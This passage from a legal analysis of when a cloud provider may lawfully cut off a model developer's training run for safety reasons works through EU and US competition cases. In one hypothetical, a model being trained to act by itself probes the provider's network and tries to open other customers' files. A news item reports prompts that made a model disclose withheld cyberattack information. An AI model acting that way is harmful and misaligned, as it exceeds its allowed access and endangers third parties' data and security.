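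A safety framework that C wrote for itself probably would not qualify under the footnote, because C competes with the companies the framework would exclude. C could improve the framework by taking its threshold from the code or from a standards body whose decisions C does not control. The footnote does not rule out other evidence of a genuine aim, so a careful private framework might still be some evidence of one.

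C's framework creates another risk if it leaves C too much discretion. In paragraph 198(d), the Commission describes a dominant company that both makes the rules and competes under them. If the rules let the company shut out competitors at its discretion, without transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory criteria and procedures, the Commission treats this as harmful by its very nature. It treats the Lithuanian railway's removal of its track the same way. In such cases, it does not have to examine the effects in the usual way.

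The example comes from a 2023 judgment about football. FIFA and UEFA ran their own competitions, decided whether anyone else could organise one, and could penalise clubs and players who took part in an unapproved one. L would say C is doing the same by writing a safety policy for model developers while selling its own model.

C would answer that FIFA regulated a whole sport, while C's policy covers only C's machines. That difference is real, and an ordinary acceptable use policy probably falls outside paragraph 198(d). But the difference matters less as C's share of the clusters that can train a frontier model grows, because C then comes close to deciding who can train one at all. C can reduce the risk fairly easily by stating what results will lead to a cutoff, giving L reasons and a chance to answer, and applying the same rules to itself. Musk posted a condition about Colossus 1 that he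 could take the computers back if a customer's AI harmed humanity. That condition contains no such criteria or procedure, so it would be a poor basis for a cutoff if SpaceX were dominant.

### Protecting the cloud and protecting the public

C has a much easier argument if L's run threatens C's own service. The European Commission lists the security and integrity of a company's services among ordinary commercial reasons, along with protection against abnormal orders and unfair conduct by customers. The Court of Justice accepted the security and integrity reason in principle in the Android Auto case.

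Suppose L is training a model to carry out computer tasks by itself, and the model starts probing C's network and trying to open other customers' files. C has to protect its other customers, and standard cloud contracts let it suspend a customer who poses a security risk, so it can stop this without claiming any responsibility for the public.

But this reason justifies only the steps the service needs. If C can remove the threat by disconnecting L's cluster from the rest of the network, it has no security reason to end the contract. C also cannot use this argument when the danger is what the finished model might help people do. A model that could help someone make a weapon may be no threat to the machines it was trained on. C would then have to defend the cutoff as protection of the public, and *Hilti* is direct authority against that defence.

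C might reply that a public disaster would also cost it money in lawsuits and lost customers. Hilti made a similar argument about its legal duty of care, and the judges refused to let a company's own reading of liability law override the competition rules. An American court would probably be more receptive to this argument.

### Business reasons in American courts

The US Supreme Court closely examined a monopolist's reasons in the *Kodak* case, where the photocopier maker had stopped selling parts to independent repair companies. Kodak said it wanted to guarantee good repairs and avoid blame for other people's mistakes. The Court thought a jury could find this reason pretextual, because there was evidence that the independent companies did good work, and Kodak still sold parts to customers who repaired their own machines. Its sales to untrained owners made it hard to believe that Kodak was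 withholding parts from professionals to protect quality.

Many courts now follow the steps set out in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001). The government had accused Microsoft of protecting its Windows monopoly against Netscape's web browser. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the government first had to prove harm to competition. Microsoft could then justify its conduct as competition on the merits, for example because it increased efficiency or made a product more appealing to consumers, as long as the justification was not a pretext. If Microsoft did so, the government had to rebut the justification or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

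The court assessed each of Microsoft's practices separately. Microsoft had made its own browser hard to remove from Windows, and defended this with general claims about the benefits of combining the two products. It lost on that point because it did not support those claims. Windows also sometimes opened Microsoft's browser even when the user had chosen another. Microsoft gave specific technical reasons for this, such as Windows features that did not work in Netscape's browser. The government did not rebut them, and Microsoft won on that point.

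C would therefore be in a better position than in the EU. It has to give a specific reason, but L bears the burden of rebutting it. C would need a reason only if L had already shown that C had monopoly power and sacrificed profit, which few plaintiffs do.

### Apple's security reasons

Apple won with a security argument in the Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023). Epic, the maker of *Fortnite*, challenged Apple's rules that iPhone users may get apps only from the App Store and must use Apple's payment system for digital purchases in those apps. Epic sued under sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act. Section 1 applied because the rules were in Apple's contract with developers, so the case was not about refusing to deal. But the judges said courts examine the conduct in essentially the same way under section 2.

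Epic argued that security and privacy were social aims, which antitrust law does not count as justifications. The judges disagreed because Apple was using security to sell phones. In surveys, 50 to 62 percent of iPhone users said security and privacy were important when they bought the device. Epic's chief executive also testified that he had chosen an iPhone partly for its security and privacy. Customers who cared more about price could buy an Android phone.

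This reasoning fits a cloud company that protects its customers' data, but less clearly one that protects the public from somebody else's model. A retailer may well choose C because C keeps intruders out, but C would need evidence that the retailer also cares which models C helps to train. Letters from customers or a contract clause they asked for would help, though a general belief that safety is good for business probably would not.

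Without such evidence, L would cite *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A professional association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and put the public at risk. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defense, holding that arguments that competition itself is harmful should be made to Congress. The Ninth Circuit read that case narrowly and stressed that Apple had not agreed with other platforms to eliminate competition between them. A supplier acting alone can make the same point. C is also arguing only that one training run is dangerous, not that competition between developers is.

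Epic next had to show that Apple could have protected users in a substantially less restrictive way. It pointed to Apple's Macs, whose users can install apps from anywhere on the internet. Developers may submit a Mac app for an automated scan, and an app that Apple has not scanned carries a warning. The judges were not persuaded because the scan does not include the human review that iPhone apps receive. Human reviewers catch tricks that software misses, such as a noughts-and-crosses game that asks for access to the camera and health data. Epic could have added human review to its proposal, but it did not explain how Apple would be paid for developers' use of its technology.

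Under the Ninth Circuit's test, an alternative must be "virtually as effective" as the existing rule without costing significantly more. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticises this as a demanding standard that defeated an alternative Apple already used on its computers. L would therefore have to prove that a narrower step, such as outside testing during a suspension, would have protected the public almost as well. In the EU, C would instead have to justify its choice of a full cutoff.

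Under the ruling, a company must do more than mention security to win. The trial judge had accepted Apple's general wish to be paid for its technology but not its 30 percent commission, and the Ninth Circuit approved of splitting a justification in this way. In a footnote, the appeal judges also doubted that requiring Apple's payment system made users safer, since the trial judge had found that Apple had not shown how its system was any different, but they did not have to decide the point. A court could similarly accept C's reason for suspending the run and reject the same reason for keeping L out once L had fixed the problem.

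### PointClickCare's security reasons

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Real Time Medical Systems, Inc. v. PointClickCare Technologies, Inc.* (2025). PointClickCare stores electronic health records for more than half of the nursing homes in the United States. Real Time analyses those records and warns staff when a patient shows early signs of serious illness. About 1,400 of the 1,700 nursing facilities it serves use PointClickCare. Real Time had been using bots to download the records, with the facilities' permission, since 2014.

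PointClickCare did not complain for about eight years. Then it decided to enter Real Time's business, and in 2022 it lost a contract with the state of Maryland to Real Time. That November it introduced CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and Real Time had staff solve them. In 2023 the two companies discussed a merger, and Real Time disclosed its methods, customers and finances. In October PointClickCare began showing puzzles that even people could not read, and blocked accounts that failed to solve them. By early November Real Time was locked out of the records of more than 700 facilities.

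PointClickCare said the bots threatened its system's security and slowed the system down. A trial judge did not believe this and ordered the company to stop using the unreadable puzzles while the case continued. The Fourth Circuit upheld the order in March 2025, agreeing that the evidence strongly suggested security and performance were "a cover for its true motivations" of hurting a competitor.

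Real Time relied on Maryland's law of unfair competition rather than the Sherman Act, so it did not have to prove monopoly power or a sacrifice of profit. It supported its claim with the 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law against blocking access to electronic health records. PointClickCare had conceded that it was blocking information unless an exception applied, so it had to prove that one did. The security exception requires a response that is tailored to a specific risk and applied consistently and without discrimination.

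No similar federal law gives developers a right to computing power, so L could not copy Real Time's claim. The opinion is useful mainly because the judges compared a security reason with the supplier's behaviour in unusual detail. It is also provisional. The full court declined to rehear the appeal, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *PointClickCare Denied En Banc Hearing to Overturn PI*, but PointClickCare has since asked the trial judge to dismiss the case. Fierce Healthcare's *PointClickCare files to dismiss RTMS' information blocking lawsuit* quotes the company's objection that the evidence behind the order was "limited and one-sided".

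Particle Health's lawsuit against Epic Systems does involve the Sherman Act, but it is at an earlier stage. Particle moves medical records between organisations, and Epic Systems, which has no connection with Epic Games, is a records company. Particle alleges, among other things, that Epic cut off Particle's customers' access to records and spread damaging claims about it (HIT Consultant, 2025). Epic replied that it was protecting patients' privacy. In September 2025 a federal judge in New York let Particle's monopolisation claims continue (Bloomberg Law, *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit*, 2025). She decided only that Particle's allegations were sufficient if true, and did not need to decide whether Epic's reason was genuine.

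### Telling a real reason from a pretext

Judges infer a supplier's motive from what it did before, during and after the cutoff. A written threshold helps the supplier most if it published the threshold before it knew which customer would cross it, but it also has to follow it. PointClickCare's written policy on bots did not specify how much use would put an account on its watch list. A witness eventually suggested ten times the normal level, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 requests a day. PointClickCare's own exhibit showed an account that had stayed well above 5,000 requests a day for more than six months before the company acted.

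C should expect L to ask about C's own models. PointClickCare did not restrict its own automated access to the records, and explained that its systems were integrated. C might similarly say that it understands its own training runs better than L's. That may be true, but it justifies testing L's model more carefully, not allowing C's model abilities that L's is denied. C's best answer would be records showing that it has paused or changed one of its own runs under the same threshold.

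A company's internal documents can affect whether a court believes its justification, and so can the lack of them. The General Court did not believe the drug company AstraZeneca when it blamed the burden of safety reporting for conduct that kept out competitors. No internal document supported this explanation, and the company had behaved differently in different countries. After the Supreme Court sent Kodak's case back for trial, Kodak claimed that it had withheld parts to protect its patents, but its parts manager testified that patents had not crossed his mind at the time.

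For C, this means that the safety staff should write down their evidence and recommendation before the cutoff. Even if the safety team is truly frightened and the sales staff have no part in the decision, the sales staff may be delighted by it, and L's lawyers will find both teams' messages. *Microsoft* helps C somewhat, because the court treated a company's intent mainly as evidence of the likely effect of its conduct. In the EU, sincerity alone would not be enough for C under *Hilti*.

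An outside evaluation is harder to dismiss as a commercial tactic. In the Particle case, the industry body Carequality had ordered Particle to correct some of its practices. Epic said in a statement that the judge called this order "entirely reasonable" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*). But Particle had accused Epic of manipulating the industry's dispute process, so an outside body helps only if it is independent. A judge would give little weight to an evaluator that C chose and paid after deciding to cut L off. C and L could instead agree on an evaluator when they sign the contract.

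Judges also ask what else the supplier tried. Technical staff at the two health companies had worked out a way for PointClickCare to export the records, so that Real Time would no longer need bots. They had built about a third of one part of it when PointClickCare stopped replying without explanation. The Fourth Circuit noted that PointClickCare could also have asked Real Time for its usernames and checked unusual downloads. C should be able to show that it asked L about the run and offered to let it continue under conditions. If L refused to answer or to allow any testing, that refusal would be some of C's best evidence.

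Timing also matters. Farella Braun + Martel warn that a platform takes more antitrust risk when it changes access while introducing a competing product. But C cannot choose when a dangerous run happens, and frontier developers release models so often that almost any cutoff will fall close to one of C's launches, so L should not win on timing alone. The case against PointClickCare was much stronger because it had tolerated the bots for years, then tightened its restrictions after it had become a competitor and seen Real Time's confidential information.

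### When there is no time to collect proof

A supplier that meets all these expectations may act too late. An outside evaluation could take weeks. If L plans to publish its model for anyone to download, nobody will be able to recall the copies afterwards, and if the model is already attacking other computers, even a day's discussion may be too long. The companies in the leading cases did not face this urgency: Hilti had years to go to the authorities, and PointClickCare had put up with the bots since 2014. It would be a mistake to demand as much proof from C on the first night as judges expected from those companies.

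But an emergency mostly justifies speed, and C can act quickly without imposing a permanent cutoff. It could suspend the run that night, keep the data and the partly trained model intact, and tell L the same day what it had found. It could also notify the AI Office or another competent authority, which would answer the objection that defeated Hilti. L and an evaluator would then have a fixed period to examine the model. C would have to prove much more to extend the suspension for months or terminate the contract, because by then it would have had time to collect evidence. No court appears to have approved this sequence, but it is more proportionate than an immediate and permanent cutoff.

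Blocking L from copying its model elsewhere is the hardest part to defend. If C allows the copy, L can restart the run on another cloud the next day, but if C refuses, it is holding a competitor's most valuable property based on its own judgement. A block of a few days while an authority decides whether to intervene seems defensible when the evidence of danger is specific. An indefinite block would be very hard to distinguish from the conduct the judges condemned in *Hilti*.

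Being lenient about emergencies is also dangerous, since any supplier can declare one. C can make its claim more believable by giving up whatever it might gain from the suspension. It could stop charging L rent for the idle cluster, and it should not use those chips to train its own model while the examination continues.

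## Cutoffs agreed with other suppliers or required by a government

If Cloud C alone cuts off Developer L, L can restart the run on another cloud that has room. To stop the run permanently, C needs the other clouds to refuse L too, or a government to forbid the run. C's legal position would be much worse if it agreed with the other clouds to refuse L than if it acted alone, but much better if a government order actually required the cutoff.

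### Why an agreement changes the law

C's best protection so far has been its modest market share, but it loses most of that protection once it makes an agreement, because section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty apply even to companies without monopoly power or a dominant position. According to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*, the main questions under section 1 are often whether the companies agreed at all and whether a court should condemn the agreement outright or study its effects. A small cloud such as CoreWeave could drop L on its own at little antitrust risk, but it would run a serious risk if it promised AWS that it would do so.

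A small cloud provider also has reason to fear the damages, because L could collect the full tripled amount from any one participant, and that participant could not use federal antitrust law to make the others pay their share.

L would still have to prove that the clouds agreed. If C publishes its findings and each of the other clouds independently decides to refuse L, there is no agreement, even though the result for L is the same. But judges can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. EU law also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly coordinate without promising anything, and the Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting can be enough. C would therefore be unwise to ask its competitors whether they plan to take L as a customer.

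### When US courts condemn a joint refusal outright

American courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, without this weighing, because those kinds almost always do harm. Joint refusals to deal, also called group boycotts, can receive either treatment.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Guild inspected shops, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court rejected its defense that it was fighting a wrong, saying the boycott would have been illegal even if every state had outlawed copying. The Court also objected that the Guild had made itself "an extra-governmental agency". Cloud providers that jointly decided which training runs could go ahead would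 face the same objection.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is closer to a safety cutoff. Radiant made a gas burner, and the American Gas Association, which tested appliances for safety, twice refused to approve it. Gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. Radiant alleged that its burner was safer than some approved ones and that its competitors influenced the tests. The lower courts dismissed the case because they saw no harm to the public as a whole. The Supreme Court reinstated it, holding that Radiant had described a per se violation. The Court did not decide whether the tests were biased, but it let a company sue over suppliers' joint refusal to provide an essential input on the basis of a safety test.

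The Court became more cautious in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest bought their stock through a cooperative, which expelled one of them without notice or a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because joint buying usually lowers costs and a cooperative needs rules. For automatic condemnation, the expelled shop first had to show that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. The Court explained that in most of the boycotts it had condemned outright, companies had cut a competitor off from a supply it needed, often had a dominant position, and had no plausible argument that the refusal made the market more efficient.

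An agreement among AWS, Microsoft and Google to refuse L would fit that description well. They receive most cloud spending, they sell models that compete with L's, and L cannot train without a cluster. A court would be more likely to judge the same agreement between two small cloud providers under the rule of reason, because L could easily go elsewhere. For the same reason, their refusal would not stop the training run.

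C would also be safer agreeing to a cutoff with a company that is not its competitor. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Court limited the per se rule on boycotts to agreements among direct competitors. If C and a chip maker agreed to keep chips from L, a judge would probably weigh the agreement's effects on competition before deciding whether it was illegal.

### Public safety as a defence of an agreement

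Even under the rule of reason, the cloud providers could have trouble getting a judge to consider safety at all, because the test is how an agreement affects competition. In *Professional Engineers*, the 1978 case about engineers who would not bid against each other on price, the trial judge made no finding on whether price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court held that he did not need to, because the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

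The clouds could argue, as Apple did, that safety attracts customers, or say that they object to one dangerous run and not to competition itself. Both arguments are weaker for a group than for one company. Customers who disliked Apple's rules could buy an Android phone, but a successful joint refusal leaves L with no other cloud to use. If C alone has misjudged the danger, another cloud can correct the mistake by serving L, which can't happen if all the clouds have agreed to refuse. That is a good reason for stricter rules on agreements, although it also means the law is strictest about the refusals most likely to stop a truly dangerous run.

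### EU law and the Slovak banks

The Court of Justice has decided a case very similar to a joint cutoff. Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company, needed accounts at Slovak banks to serve its customers in Slovakia. Three large banks that competed with it agreed to close its accounts and not to open new ones. One of them, Slovenská sporiteľňa, defended the agreement by arguing that Akcenta had no licence to operate in Slovakia.

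In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), the Court held that Akcenta's alleged illegality made no difference. Public authorities, not private companies, are responsible for enforcing the law, and the banks could have complained to those authorities. Judges would probably reason the same way if C and its competitors jointly cut L off for breaking the EU AI Act.

EU competition law can allow agreements that serve a public interest, even if they restrict competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court let the Dutch bar association forbid lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the association could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect their clients' secrets. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their bans for using a steroid. The Court accepted that fair sport and athletes' health can justify anti-doping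 rules, provided that the limits and penalties go no further than necessary.

In *Superleague* (2023), the case about FIFA and UEFA's control over new football competitions, the Court ruled out this route for agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Such agreements are so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove their effects. The Slovak banks' agreement was one, and an agreement to refuse L by name probably would be too.

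C could still rely on Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement if it produces benefits such as technical progress, passes a fair share of them to consumers, restricts competition no more than those benefits require, and leaves real competition in the market. C would have to prove all four conditions. Avoiding a disaster is a large benefit, but C would have to show why reporting to the AI Office could not have prevented the disaster. C's case would be strongest if the refusal lasted only a few days, while the office decided what to do.

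### Sharing warnings and agreeing on standards

C can help other clouds recognise a danger without agreeing with them on a response. It could describe the model's behaviour and the tests that exposed it. Antitrust cases about shared information have mostly concerned prices, costs and business plans. C should leave out L's launch dates, customers and chip orders, because the other clouds may compete with L and would learn its secrets.

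Even so, companies are nervous about such conversations. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He said antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a competitor's answers. In 2014 the US agencies said that antitrust was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity threats, but they have not issued similar guidance for AI. In late 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

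*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how US policy could allow joint testing, shared information and pooled resources. The Mercatus Center asked the agencies to presume that genuine joint research on AI helps competition if the companies keep it within reasonable limits. Neither proposal would do much to protect clouds that agreed to refuse L.

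A common standard falls between a warning and a boycott. Cloud providers might accept the same test for dangerous abilities, then decide separately whether to serve a developer whose model fails it. But competitors can corrupt such a process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down plastic pipes by 394 to 390. The steel companies cited fire hazards, but the Supreme Court refused them immunity from an antitrust claim. It said private standard-setting needs procedures that keep companies with an economic interest from biasing the process.

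EU law generally allows standards if anyone may take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, companies can get access to the standard on fair terms, and compliance is voluntary. The last condition matters most here, because a standard that requires every cloud provider to refuse a developer that fails the test becomes a joint refusal, as the gas association's seal did.

### AI companies' request for an exemption

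Developers want antitrust relief mainly so they can slow their own work together. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business and the chair of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. OpenAI's Sam Altman later said that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption.

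Four subscribers to AI services sued the companies within a week. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, but they don't object to each company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk. These are only allegations, but C should consider how the plaintiffs used public statements before it publishes a warning about L that calls on other clouds to refuse it too.

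Officials have given the companies little encouragement. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi, said his staff monitored cooperation in AI but that he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The EU's top competition enforcer suggested that competition reduces the risks of AI, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports.

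Outside experts are unevenly divided. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust specialists questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One cited *Professional Engineers* as a reason not to let agencies treat safety benefits as making up for lost competition. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

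A bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further than guidance. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it on 23 July with two members of the House. Schiff's office presents it mainly as a defence against foreign distillation in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), but its text is broader. The bill would protect agreements that reduce certain AI risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" development or training, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing. The risks include help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

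Read literally, the bill could allow C and its competitors to refuse L jointly. It does not say that companies may limit only their own models, and its exclusion of boycotts applies to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements that limit training. C would not need to wait for approval, so it could send the notice the same night. But courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a judge might hesitate to let companies stop an outsider's training run under a provision that seems to be about limiting their own runs.

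C would also have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for safety, with no more than an insubstantial part of its action serving any other aim. That would be hard for a company that sells a competing model. The Justice Department could still obtain an injunction if the agreement was likely to make AI risks worse overall. The bill would not change EU law.

The Just Security article supports the bill, and its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors. The article argues that agency guidance would not stop private plaintiffs, and the *Buist* case illustrates this. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation. Congress had not enacted one when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued in September.

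Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate under existing law than the debate suggests. One possible route is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets officials sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement gain a defence to antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose, so this route would suit a plan made in advance better than an emergency.

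### When a government orders the cutoff

Competition rules apply to what companies do on their own initiative, so C is generally not liable for cutting off L if legislation or a binding order leaves it no choice. The European Commission refers to this principle in footnote 22 of its 2026 Guidelines. C has no such defence if an official merely encourages the cutoff. Deutsche Telekom tried to rely on its regulator's approval of its prices, but the Court of Justice upheld its fine in 2010 because the company could still have changed them.

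The AI Act does not obviously give C such an order. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it would address that decision to L, not C. C could then argue that continuing the run would help L defy the decision. That argument would be much stronger if the decision covered training as well as sales.

In American courts, the protection a government order gives C depends on which authority issued it. A federal statute displaces antitrust law only where the two clearly conflict, as they would if obeying a valid order meant C had to stop serving L. A U.S. state can protect C if it has clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises the result. A foreign government's order can also protect C. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), oil companies that had stopped selling Venezuelan crude to an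 American refiner won because Venezuela's government had forbidden the sales.

Regulatory duties do not excuse every cutoff that a company says they justify. Federal law required the New York Stock Exchange to police its members. The Exchange ordered them to disconnect their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the Exchange because it had given him no notice, reasons or chance to respond.

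Informal approval gives companies much less protection. Oil companies that jointly bought surplus petrol in the 1930s to raise prices said federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that it made no difference if officials had "winked at" the scheme, because Congress had provided a formal way to authorise such plans and the companies had not used it. If a White House official phones three cloud providers and says he would rather nobody served L, they should ask for a written order and its legal basis.

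### Amazon and Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon, which both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, told the government about a danger without cutting anyone off. Its researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to give information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold (Nolan, 2026).

According to Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon, the company first told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that models from other developers also worried him. Sources close to Amazon have an obvious interest in making it sound as if Jassy had not planned to raise the problem on the call. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic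 AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) independently cited one person who said Jassy was among several technology leaders to raise concerns that week.

The next day the administration ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would disable both models worldwide, Nellis reported for Reuters. The company replied that the prompts had exposed only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and that other leading models could also find them. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

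If Anthropic had sued Amazon for using the government to hurt a competitor, it would almost certainly have lost under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railways had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would damage the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies from seeking government action, even if they want to destroy their competitors. In *Pennington* (1965), it applied the same rule to lobbying of the secretary of labor, so the rule should also cover a conversation with the treasury secretary. Companies may also lobby together, so C and its competitors could ask the federal government to forbid L's run, although they could not safely agree to refuse L themselves.

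The protection does not cover shams, in which a company uses the government process itself to harm a competitor and does not care about the outcome, for instance by filing hopeless objections to delay the competitor's licence. Amazon's conduct does not fit this exception, because the harm to Anthropic came from the government's decision. Some courts also withdraw protection for deliberate lies, particularly when officials act like judges and rely on the parties for facts. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but did not suggest in its reply that Amazon invented it.

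Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* suggests that Amazon had commercial motives. Anthropic had recently promised to spend large sums on Google's cloud and rented SpaceX's data centre, and Amazon was developing its own AI tools for finding security flaws. This is speculation, and the article expresses doubt that Amazon, with billions invested in Anthropic, wanted to cripple it. The motive would not matter under *Noerr*. Anthropic would also struggle to prove that Jassy caused the order, since Nolan reports that fears of unauthorised Chinese access contributed to it.

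Amazon's immunity would have covered only its request, so it would have needed a separate defence if it had also switched off Anthropic's servers. EU law has no exact equivalent of the doctrine, but a dominant company can normally report a danger to the authorities as long as it does not mislead them. In 2012 the Court of Justice upheld a finding that AstraZeneca had abused its dominant position by misleading patent offices.

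For a supplier worried about liability, then, reporting a customer to the authorities is far safer than cutting it off. But L could lose just as much from a hasty government order as from a supplier's hasty cutoff, and it would have no antitrust claim against the supplier that prompted the order. The authorities therefore need to test the supplier's evidence themselves, and they had about a day to do so in Anthropic's case.

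### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A supplier can also go further than an order requires. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 percent. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's staff from their email and Microsoft Teams. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and received no warning, and that no American or Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff, before the court ruled, and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

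The sanctions forbid companies under EU jurisdiction from making money or "economic resources" available to Nayara. Email accounts for workers in India may not count as economic resources, and EU law may not have covered every part of Microsoft's service there. Microsoft restored service quickly, which is some evidence that the sanctions did not clearly require a full suspension, though it may have received assurances from officials in the meantime.

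The sanctions regulation protects a company that withholds resources in good faith because it believes the rules require this, unless it was negligent. Competition law has no such general protection for a supplier that misreads an order. Nobody could seriously accuse Microsoft of trying to remove a competitor, because it does not sell petrol. C would find it harder to explain why it chose the broadest reading of an order against L. C should ask the authority to confirm in writing what the order covers, and keep providing everything else.

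## How quickly a regulator or court can order service restored

Enel waited about seven years for a final ruling against Google over Android Auto. If Developer L had to wait that long for its cluster, it might win damages, but its half-trained model would be worthless. Whether a cutoff lasts therefore depends largely on what a judge or authority orders in the first weeks or months, before anyone has decided whether Cloud C broke the law. EU competition law calls such orders interim measures, and the nearest American equivalent is a preliminary injunction.

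### What L has to show

The European Commission can order interim measures under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 if it finds "at first sight" that a company has infringed the competition rules, and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. L's own losses do not meet the second condition, so L would have to persuade the Commission that L's absence or delay would do lasting damage to competition between model developers. L also cannot force the Commission to act, because the Regulation lets the Commission impose these measures only on its own initiative. The law firm Steptoe, in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, attributes the rare use of this power to the fairly high burden of proof.

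National competition authorities have similar powers. L could also ask a national court for an urgent order, without having to persuade an authority to take up its case.

In the United States, L would go to a judge. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show four things:

1. It is likely to win the case.
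2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours it.
4. The order is in the public interest.

Harm is irreparable if money could not make up for it later. A month of lost sales usually does not qualify, but the collapse of L's business might. The Ninth Circuit, unlike the Fourth, accepts "serious questions" about the merits in place of a likely win if the hardship falls much more heavily on the plaintiff. Judges are also more reluctant to order a company to do something than to order it to stop, so L would argue that it only wants to preserve the arrangement that existed before the dispute.

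An American judge must consider the public interest, and C can raise the danger under that heading. The EU test has no separate step for this, so the Commission would consider the danger when deciding whether C had an objective justification, and therefore whether there was an apparent infringement. Any measures it orders must also be proportionate.

### Meta shuts rival assistants out of WhatsApp

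The Commission used this power against an AI company in June 2026. Meta lets businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. Developers of general-purpose AI assistants also used it to let people message ChatGPT or smaller assistants on WhatsApp.

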